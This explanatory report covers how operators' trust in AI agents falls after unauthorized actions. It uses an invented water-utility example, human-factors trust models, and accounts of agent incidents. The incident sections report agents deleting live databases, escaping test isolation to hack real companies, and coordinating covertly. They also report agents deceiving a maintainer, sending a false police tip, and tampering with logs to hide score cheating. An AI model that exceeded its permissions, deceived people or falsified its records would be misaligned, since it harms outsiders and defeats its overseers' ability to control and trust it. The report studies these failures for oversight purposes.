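# Loss of Operator Trust in an AI System, and How Organisations Should Respond

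## What does it mean to trust an automated system, and when has it exceeded its authority?

Trust in automation is people's attitude towards a machine that does part of their work when they cannot be sure how well it will perform. Human-factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, have written about it since the 1970s, mostly in relation to aircraft, ships and industrial plant. The subject now also includes artificial intelligence (AI) systems that organisations allow to act for them through accounts and control equipment. When such a system does something nobody permitted, the people responsible for it must decide how much to rely on it. Their feelings are a poor guide, because staff can lose trust in a reliable system after one bad night or keep trusting a faulty one for months.

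In an invented example, a town water utility uses an AI agent to schedule its pumps. The agent reads tank levels, the demand forecast and the price of electricity, and makes 40 schedule changes a day, or 14,600 a year. Its instructions let it choose which pumps run and when, but not change the upper pressure limit, which the engineers set to protect old pipe. One night the agent raises that limit, runs the pumps harder than the engineers allow, and fills the hilltop tank while electricity is cheap. No water mains break. The shift supervisor finds the change at six in the morning. "Operator" can mean the supervisor or the utility, and the two may well disagree about what to do next.

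### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something acting on a person's behalf will serve that person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. If either condition is missing, trust matters little. For example, a supervisor who checks every pump command before it takes effect hardly needs to trust the software that proposed it.

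Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. The most widely used definition when they wrote, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, makes it a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. Lee and See separate the two using a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behaviour, that is, whether the operator lets the system act, checks it or takes over.

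The distinction matters because workload, time pressure and self-confidence change what people do without changing what they think of the machine. A supervisor alone on a holiday night may leave the agent running even though she distrusts it. A colleague who trusts it completely may run a pump by hand because that is quicker than setting up the task. So the utility cannot measure its staff's trust in the agent by counting the hours they leave it on.

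Trustworthiness is a property of the system. Lee and See plot trust against it on a graph, and trust is calibrated along the diagonal, where the two match. Above the diagonal people overtrust the system, and below it they distrust a system that could do the job. Lee and See also use "resolution" for how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and "specificity" for whether it attaches to the right part of the system at the right time. A supervisor whose trust has high specificity might trust the agent's schedules on an ordinary weekday, but trust them less during a heatwave or after engineers have replaced a pump.

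Lee and See label the horizontal axis "automation capability", with "trustworthiness" in brackets underneath. Equating the two was reasonable for the controllers of 2004, which mostly failed because they couldn't do something, but it fits an AI agent less well. An agent that can get around a pressure limit is more capable than one that stops at the limit, yet the utility has less reason to trust it with the pumps. Trustworthiness therefore has to include staying within bounds as well as doing the task.

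Poorly calibrated trust can do harm whether it is too high or too low. The standard terms come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, who use "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for neglect of automation that would have helped. "Use" is their neutral term for voluntarily switching automation on or off. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. An example of disuse is the rejection of automated controllers by workers in some paper mills.

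False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, often because designers ignore how rare the real event is. Suppose an alarm checks for a burst water main every hour and goes off in 1% of the checks when there is no burst. It will raise nearly 88 false alarms a year. If the town has one real burst that year, a supervisor who has learned to ignore the alarm is behaving sensibly but will probably miss the burst.

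Parasuraman and Riley add a fourth term, "abuse", for designers and managers who automate a function without considering the effect on the people who still work alongside it. If the utility cut its night shift to one person because the agent was performing well, whoever drew up the rota is partly responsible for a change that went unnoticed until six.

Lee and See group the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and has done, including its record of reliability. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it for that. People also infer one ground from another, such as when they take a good record as a sign of a sound method. Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several grounds and volatile when it rests on one. Lee and See report that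 trust based only on a record of reliability is more fragile than trust based on an understanding of motives. Much of that evidence comes from studies of trust between people, and they treat extending it to machines as a separate problem.

Before the incident, the utility's trust rested almost entirely on performance, because it had seen thousands of good schedules and had only a vague idea of how the agent produced them. Judged on performance alone, the night of the override was a success, since the tank was full and the power was cheap. But the override damaged the other two grounds for trust. The supervisor had assumed that the agent's method treated the limit as fixed, and it did not. Recording the override as one more of the agent's 14,600 entries a year would leave out most of what she has learned.

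### When the output is a command to a machine

An AI agent here means software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through tools, accounts or control equipment. The model is usually only one component of the agent, alongside ordinary software that passes it information, carries out its commands and returns the results.

Operational technology (OT) is the equipment that receives those commands. *Operational Technology Security*, a web page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies the term to programmable systems that monitor or control physical devices and processes, and so detect or cause a direct change in the physical world. OT includes industrial controls, building automation and transport systems, as well as the utility's pumps, valves and pressure gauges and the computers that run them.

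Engineers often describe such plant with the Purdue model, which runs from sensors and actuators at level 0, through local controllers and supervisory screens, to business networks at levels 4 and 5. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries applied the model to show where AI is used. According to their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while large language models (the kind behind chatbots) typically work at the business levels, perhaps on data exported from the plant. The agencies' examples for level 3, the site-wide supervisory layer, are maintenance predictions and recommendations to a human operator. The invented agent goes further, because it changes the settings itself.

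The step from giving answers to issuing commands is large because a reader can doubt, check or discard a wrong answer, but a wrong command goes straight to a motor. By the time anyone reads about it, the pressure has already risen, and restoring the old setting will not repair a cracked main. The people at risk are mostly townspeople who never chose to rely on the agent and do not know it exists. For this reason, CISA and its partners use "safety" to mean only physical safety, and their examples of systems that can harm people or property include dams, wastewater treatment and traffic control.

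Stopping an automated system isn't always safe either. Switching off an office chatbot is inconvenient, but if a town's pumps stop, the town will run out of water when the tanks empty. The utility can take the agent out of service only if it has a fallback mode, meaning people or simpler controls that can run the pumps in the meantime.

### Three causes of an unauthorized action

An action is unauthorized if it falls outside what the operator permitted, whatever the outcome. If the agent had chosen a poor schedule within its instructions and a pipe had burst, that would have been bad work within its authority. The agent exceeded its authority when it raised the limit, even though nothing broke. The override could have happened in at least three ways.

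It could have been a mistake. An engineer may have mislabelled a field in the control system, so that the agent wrote a new pressure limit where it should have written a pump speed. Or the model may have drifted, the agencies' term for losing accuracy as conditions move away from the training data. A new housing estate on the network might be enough to cause this.

It could have been an attack. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material the agent will read, and the model treats it as an instruction. The planted text might be a line in a maintenance note saying that engineering had approved a higher limit. An attacker could also have tampered with the model beforehand and left a backdoor, a hidden trigger for behaviour the operator never sees in testing.

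Alternatively, the agent could have chosen the override itself. Its task was to fill the tank cheaply, the limit stood in the way, and its account happened to have permission to change the limit. This explanation doesn't require malice or anything much like a human motive. A system that searches widely for ways to reach a goal can find one that involves overriding a restriction.

How widely operators should distrust the agent depends on why it raised the limit. If a field was mislabelled, they have little reason to doubt the agent's other work once someone has corrected the label. If the agent followed an injected instruction, they have reason to doubt everything it reads from the same source, and its ability to tell information from orders. If it raised the limit because the limit was in its way, they also have reason to doubt that it will follow any other restriction that exists only as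 a sentence in its instructions.

### The October 2026 definitions

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) gave this last kind of event an official name in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The document uses "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI because an executive order of 29 September imposed the term on federal agencies. Section 3 of the order, as printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in US law, so it does not imply a machine more intelligent than people.

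The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has imposed to set the scope of a task or ensure human oversight. Those policies may be explicit or implicit, so the utility's rule could count even if nobody had written it down. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. A near-miss stops short of a control incident but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the pump controller had rejected the agent's new pressure value, the attempt would probably count as a near-miss. A utility that recorded only physical damage would have no record of either event.

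The definition sets no threshold for "significant". The agencies mention the nature of the actions and the degree of impact as factors in severity, and they list severity scores among the areas for future work. The definition also has no test of intent. On a plain reading, it covers an agent's mistakes as well as its choice of a forbidden means, provided the action broke through a control. In a National Law Review article, lawyers at Epstein Becker Green treat "uninstructed" as the critical qualifier and ask whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

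The agencies do not count prompt injection or backdoored models as the primary cause of a control incident, because they class the resulting actions as instructed, though by the wrong person. This exclusion makes sense beside the older legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers events that jeopardise information or information systems without lawful authority. In that definition the system is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network unprompted. But a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and the manipulation of physical actuators, which is close to what happened at the invented utility.

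The document is voluntary and meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Its practices "may also apply to deployers", such as a water utility. In a statement quoted by The Vanguard USA, CISA described the focus more narrowly, as particularly on systems that developers have not yet deployed and that run with reduced safeguards. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green nevertheless expect the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, and the two definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation.

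In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects to the line the agencies drew. He calls the exclusion of injected and backdoored behaviour a blind spot for organisations that deploy agents or are harmed by other people's. He has a commercial interest in the subject, and the complaint is partly unfair, since existing cybersecurity guidance covers attacks. The harder problem behind it is that the definition depends on who or what prompted the action, which the supervisor does not know at six in the morning. She has a log entry showing that the agent's account changed a pressure limit at a certain time, but a mislabelled field, a planted note or a forbidden shortcut would each have produced the same entry.

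Asking the agent why it acted will not settle the matter because, as the Mitiga executive puts it, its answer is a claim and not evidence. CISA and its partners list the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions among the risks of AI in operational technology, and they expect it to lengthen recovery. Japan's AI Safety Institute similarly says that incident frameworks in general do not deal adequately with reasons for a decision that nobody can observe. Responders may then fail to see how far an incident extends, and may suspend far more than they need to.

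So the definitions are better suited to classifying an incident after an investigation than to starting a response. If the utility acts early on a guess about the cause, it may leave the real cause in place. If it assumes a mistake, it may correct the label and restart the agent with an attacker's note still in the maintenance file. If it assumes an attack, it may clean out the file, change the passwords and hand the pumps back to an agent that will raise the limit again the next time the limit is in the way. The supervisor can establish straight away what the agent changed and what else its account can reach, and she has to base her first steps on that.

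## What have AI agents done without authorization since 2025?

Since July 2025, a number of organisations have had to work out what an AI agent changed and what else it could reach. Some were using the agent in their business, and others, mainly AI developers, were testing it. The tests are better documented because testers keep a transcript of each run, but they put agents under conditions that few businesses would choose.

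### Agents at work in businesses

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without his approval. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried Replit's restore function anyway and recovered the data in a few minutes.

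In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services service that shows customers their spending failed in one Chinese region for about 13 hours. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make a change, and that Kiro had chosen to delete and rebuild the service's environment. Amazon disputes that the agent caused the outage and blames user error. It says an engineer's role had wider permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. Both accounts could be true, since wide permissions would explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment but not why it chose to. It is harder to say whether the deletion was unauthorized, because the permissions allowed it but nobody at Amazon seems to have wanted it.

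PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, had a coding agent working on a test version of its system in April 2026. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent had trouble with its credentials, found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database and the backups stored with it in about nine seconds. PocketOS had created the key for a much narrower purpose. The hosting company later recovered the data.

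In all three cases people found out quickly, because a missing database or a failed service is hard to overlook. An agent that had altered only a few records would have been much harder to catch.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment and had permission to attack only the practice targets. The agents bypassed the isolation, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI attributes most of this to an internal research model comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks.

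Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had approved. According to a summary of the investigation, noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seem to have wanted to learn how the exercises' scoring software worked so that they could get a good score.

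Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. The agents entered its production systems on 11 July, and it cut off their access on 13 July. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI identified them as its own models on 21 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. For eight days after shutting the agents out, Hugging Face therefore could not ask their operator what instructions they had been given, and could not tell whether the intrusion was a control incident or a deliberate attack.

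OpenAI had earlier chances to notice the problem. By its own account, its agents first communicated with each other unexpectedly in May and caused an outage in its test infrastructure in early July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Nobody outside OpenAI could see those signs, and the victims were the first outsiders to learn of the problem.

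### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its test records on 23 July. It reviewed 141,006 runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which one of its Claude models had broken into a real company's systems. All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve hidden text. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where to look. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which supplied the exercises, knew that the models had internet access.

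According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the most serious harm occurred because an evaluation's fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

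Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application, and it stopped when it concluded that the company was real. This was better than the other two models' behaviour, but it may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same transcript.

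The earliest of these intrusions dated from April, and the two companies that Anthropic managed to reach at first had noticed nothing. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that had gone undetected for about seven months. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, after it tried and failed to abort its task. The July search had missed this incident because Anthropic, in a hurry to disclose, had relied on an AI agent that overlooked a whole set of transcripts. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity.

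### Ten runs out of 122

At the end of July the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. By then the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had found a case of its own. It had set agents the same kind of hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models, and in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, most of them part of one sustained effort by a single agent. In the most serious action, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

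AISI had permitted the agents to use the internet so that they could download tools. Nobody had told them not to deceive outsiders, because this hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. The activity began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

AISI's figure of 10 out of 122, or 8.2%, comes from long attempts at a difficult hacking problem, not routine decisions about pumps. The water utility therefore can't apply it to the agent's 14,600 schedule changes a year and expect nearly 1,200 unauthorized ones. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking in released products, and in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks make models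 more likely to misbehave, though some agents did so even with everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

The average was 8.2%, but the rate also varied widely between the seven models. Such actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (about 3%), and none of the other five models' 44. The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

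The rate can vary several-fold between tests. In September Anthropic published results from a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models. A third test might give Mythos 5 a much lower rate than either of the first two, and neither of those resembles pump scheduling. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. But its result shows that an agent can deceive real people in pursuit of a task when nobody has asked it to, which until then had been largely a theoretical worry.

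### Forms, fees and a false tip

The cases Anthropic disclosed in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), look more like office work. Models ran commands on a server, submitted forms they should not have, reached restricted data and got around limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that a model which cannot finish a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping.

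On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model sent the police site a false tip, written as if from someone who recalled seeing a person matching the description nearby, although the page described no suspect. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions ruled out steps such as logging in or sharing personal information but did not forbid submitting forms. The US guidance's mention of implicit policies is useful here because an employee with the same instructions would have known not to send a false murder tip, even without a written rule against it.

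The tip did no damage because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and notified the police on 7 October. The police had not known about it until then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), and called the delay "unacceptable".

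Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The department did not process them because they were all incomplete. In a separate test, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before submitting a form, but it submitted several times, apparently expecting one more confirmation page. One of the data cases happened outside testing, when an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for internal work and the model queried a state agency's database without paying the fee.

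Anthropic describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI, described them as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". They disagree less than they seem to, because Anthropic is talking about damage and the White House about permission. The word "fraudulent" is doubtful, though, because Anthropic interprets the transcript in the Philadelphia case as showing the model producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic adds that further analysis may change its view.

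OpenAI's agents also interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

In late October, an AI system got into Anthropic's sales, human-resources and IT systems through a weakness in another company's business software, according to a Turkish newspaper report, Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026). Anthropic closed off the access the same day and said that the intruder had not reached users' messages, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This case belongs with the others only if no person directed the intruder. If someone did, the agent was doing what its operator wanted, and the event was an ordinary cyberattack carried out with an AI agent.

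### Wide access, late detection and unreliable accounts

In nearly every case, the agent had access to more than its task required. PocketOS's agent needed a test system and found a key to the live one. Anthropic's models needed a practice network but had access to the whole internet. AISI's agents needed to download tools but could also write to strangers. OpenAI's agents are the exception, because they had to get around their isolation first. Anthropic believes the four break-ins by its models would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. Narrower access would probably have prevented most of the other cases too, whatever the models were inclined to do.

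Unauthorized actions were detected fastest when somebody was monitoring the systems the agent touched. Hugging Face shut the agents out two days after they entered its production systems, and AISI picked up a signal in its network traffic after three days. Detection took months when it depended on somebody reviewing old transcripts. If the water utility took 72 days to find an unauthorized change, its agent would have made 2,880 schedule changes in the meantime. The number of known cases is a minimum, because several of the affected organisations noticed nothing and Anthropic's first search missed an incident in its own files.

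The agents' own explanations have misled people with far more expertise than a shift supervisor. In July Anthropic attributed its incidents largely to the models' belief that they were in a simulation, because their written reasoning regularly described the real internet as simulated. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the match between what a model does and what its developers intend. In September Anthropic withdrew its explanation and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

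Anthropic changed its view after several experiments on Mythos 5. Researchers re-ran the model from points in the original transcript, adding evidence that its environment was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. This reasoning could mislead software as well as people. One of Anthropic's new automated monitors, which reads what models write as they work, would have missed the incident because it accepted the claim that nothing was real.

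Some agents went further and altered, or tried to alter, the records of what they had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs so that the scoring software would accept their cheating. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were falsified. When people publicly challenged the code that AISI's agent had submitted, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents, one of which involved Mythos 5, the model that AISI's agent ran on. So even if a model has left an honest record once, operators cannot count on it to do so again.

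Most of this evidence comes from the companies whose models misbehaved, and they have an interest in how serious the misbehaviour looks. Anthropic's reversal shows that a company can correct itself to its own disadvantage, but the reversal took six weeks and far more analysis than most operators could do. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

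### Applying the record to infrastructure

The agents in these cases reached databases, code repositories, cloud accounts and web forms. None of the cases involved the control equipment of a power station, a water system or a railway. An agent may still have exceeded its authority in a plant without anyone noticing. AI developers find such cases by searching their stored transcripts, and a utility without such records could not do this.

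The behaviour probably carries over to plant operations better than the outcomes do. A model that gets around a fee to finish a query might also get around a pressure limit to fill a tank, because both restrictions keep it from completing its task. This is an inference from other kinds of work, but a utility would be unwise to assume that the behaviour won't carry over.

The mild outcomes are much less reassuring. Lemkin restored his database, a maintainer refused the malicious code, and a spam filter stopped the murder tip. Each action was either reversed or blocked before it did harm, but a wrong command to a pump may be impossible to stop or reverse.

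On the other hand, many plants have protections that these agents never encountered, such as a relief valve that opens at a fixed pressure whatever the software commands. The cases therefore provide no evidence of how agents behave around such equipment. A utility can use these cases to decide what to test for, such as whether its agent stops when a limit makes the task impossible, but not to estimate how often its agent would raise the limit.

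## How does an operator's trust fall after a failure?

The shift supervisor at the hypothetical water utility will lose trust in the pump-scheduling agent long before anyone can estimate how often it raises pressure limits. Human-factors researchers have studied such losses of trust since the early 1990s, mostly by asking people to run a simulated plant, introducing a fault, and recording how much they trust the controls and whether they keep using them. Trust tends to fall quickly and recover slowly, but it can recover while the fault is still there, and people who distrust a machine do not always stop using it.

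### Faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) summarises the design of an influential experiment that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could run automatically or control by hand. They completed 60 trials over three days, ten of them for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and fell steeply after both faults.

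Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), covers four experiments on a plant of this kind. He found that a fault continued to affect trust for several trials. He and Moray described this delay with a time-series model, an equation that predicts each trust rating from trust in the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a pump fault has occurred.

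Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, use a simpler equation:

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n) + noise

Here T(n) is trust at step n, B(n) is the operator's current belief about the automation's capability, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast trust adjusts to belief. Gao and Lee set s at 0.5, which had fitted the data from an earlier study of a similar task. Suppose a supervisor's trust is 0.80 and a fault cuts her estimate of the system's capability to 0.20. Without the noise, her trust will be 0.50 after one step, 0.35 after two and 0.28 after three. It will recover just as gradually once she believes the system is sound.

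Gao and Lee call this delay "inertia". Because of it, staff who are asked about the agent the morning after the override may report more trust in it than they would later in the week.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

People may keep using automation after their trust in it falls if they have even less confidence in their own manual control. By 1994 Lee and Moray had found that participants used the automatic controls when their trust in them exceeded their self-confidence, and took over when it did not. In Lee's thesis, a model combining trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much participants used the three automatic controllers.

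Gao and Lee model an operator's preference for automatic control as trust minus self-confidence. The operator switches between automatic and manual control only when that preference passes a threshold in one direction or the other. They compared the model with data from 24 people who had run a simulated juice plant for 38 four-minute trials, with faults that grew larger as the trials went on. Within a trial, participants usually spent either all of their time or none of it in automatic control, which is the pattern a threshold would produce. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance. However, Gao and Lee chose some of its settings by searching for values that fitted the same data, so the result is better evidence that the model can describe these people's behaviour than that it could have predicted it.

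The best-fitting threshold was 0.27. At that threshold, two supervisors whose trust has fallen to 0.50 could act differently. One rates her own ability to run the pumps at 0.60, so her preference is −0.10 and she leaves the agent on. The other has run pumps by hand for 20 years and rates himself at 0.90, so his preference is −0.40 and he takes over. The utility would be wrong to conclude that he trusts the agent less.

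Operators may also misjudge their own ability. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, report that participants switched to manual control when a fault made automatic control impossible. But when a disturbance affected manual control, very few switched to automatic, even when staying in manual led to a catastrophic failure. So an organisation that replaces a distrusted system with people should also check how well those people can do the job, especially if the system has been doing it for a year.

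### What one failure costs

Two faults in 60 trials are too few to measure how much a single failure matters. Yang and colleagues therefore gave 75 people (average age 23) a task in which failures were common. Participants studied 150 pictures, then had to pick out the ones they had seen from 40 pairs. For each pair, they gave a first answer, received advice from an automated aid, gave a final answer, learned whether it was right, and rated their trust in the aid, which the researchers converted to a 0–100 scale. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

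| Participant's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

An error by the aid therefore lowered trust roughly two to four times as much as a correct answer raised it. If each error lowers trust by 4.2 points and each correct answer raises it by 1.6, trust holds steady only if the aid is right about 72% of the time. The size of each change did not depend significantly on the aid's overall reliability. Less reliable aids ended with lower trust because they failed more often. Average trust after the last trial was 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

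Trust fell by 5.0 points when bad advice led a participant who had been right to a wrong final answer, but by only 3.7 when the participant ignored the advice and was right. Psychologists call this outcome bias, judging a decision by how things turned out. Yang and colleagues find it disconcerting, because the aid's advice was equally wrong in both cases. At the utility, no water mains broke on the night of the override. If the staff reason like these participants, their trust in the agent will fall less than if a main had burst, although the agent would have done the same thing.

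Even a harmless failure reduces trust somewhat. Muir and Moray, in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), found that any sign of incompetence in the automation of a simulated plant significantly reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's performance. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since a drop of 3.7 points is still a loss of trust.

### A model that counts successes and failures

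*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) presents a model in which a failure can weigh more than a success. The model represents trust as a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Each success adds a fixed amount to α, each failure adds a fixed amount to β, and the predicted level of trust is α/(α + β). Guo and Yang estimate the two amounts separately for each person, and for most people the amount for a failure is larger.

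Suppose that α is 8 and β is 2, so trust is 8/(8 + 2) = 0.80, and, for illustration, that a failure has a weight of 5 and a success a weight of 1. One failure raises β to 7 and lowers trust to 8/15, or 0.53. Ten successes in a row raise it to 18/25, or 0.72, and it takes 20 in total to return to 28/35, or 0.80. If failures and successes had equal weight, four successes would be enough.

The utility's agent makes 40 schedule changes a day, so it could complete twenty successes in about 12 hours. If the supervisor's trust followed these numbers, it would be back at 0.80 by then, even if nobody had found out why the agent raised the limit.

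Under this model, if the system's reliability r stays constant, trust settles at r × S/(r × S + (1 − r) × F), where S and F are the weights of a success and a failure. With the weights above, a system that is right 95% of the time ends up with trust of about 0.79. The model also implies that a failure lowers trust less after a long record than after a short one. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, describes something similar in automated driving, where trust is unstable at first and settles with experience.

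Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones that searched for threats. After ten training trials, the model received one trust rating in every ten and predicted the rest. Its average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's time-series model. Guo and Yang's model was less accurate for people whose trust fluctuated throughout, and four participants reported very low trust almost all the time. An average can therefore be a poor guide to how any one supervisor will react.

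The model does not work for an unauthorized action that follows a long good record. If the same supervisor had watched the agent make good schedule changes for a full year, adding 14,600 to α, one failure would lower her trust only from 0.9999 to 0.9995. That drop is too small for someone who has just learned that the agent can override a safety limit. Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability is constant and that each task clearly succeeds or fails, with the result known at once. The model cannot represent a task that succeeds by a forbidden method.

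### Abandoning a system that works

In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave the name "algorithm aversion" to people's tendency to give up on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Their participants could earn money by betting on either an algorithm's or a person's forecasts of, for example, how well students would do at business school. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

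Lee and See had already collected similar evidence. In a 2002 experiment, people were more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one, although they said they preferred the automated one. In another, participants running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand a pump over to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person, but the same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants' trust in the controller had more influence on this decision when they knew the controller was a machine. The researchers suggest that people feel they share responsibility with a colleague but bear it alone when they delegate to a machine. The supervisor responsible for the town's water has good reason to feel the same way.

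Once people have switched a system off, they may have no way of finding out that they were wrong to do so. Gao and Lee distinguish automation whose performance people can always see from automation that reveals its performance only while it is in use. An air traffic controller can watch how the radar is working without relying on its information, but nobody can tell how well a photocopier sorts pages without letting it sort some. Similarly, a utility that has switched off its pump-scheduling agent can't see how well the agent would perform. It could see more by letting the agent go on producing schedules that nobody carries out.

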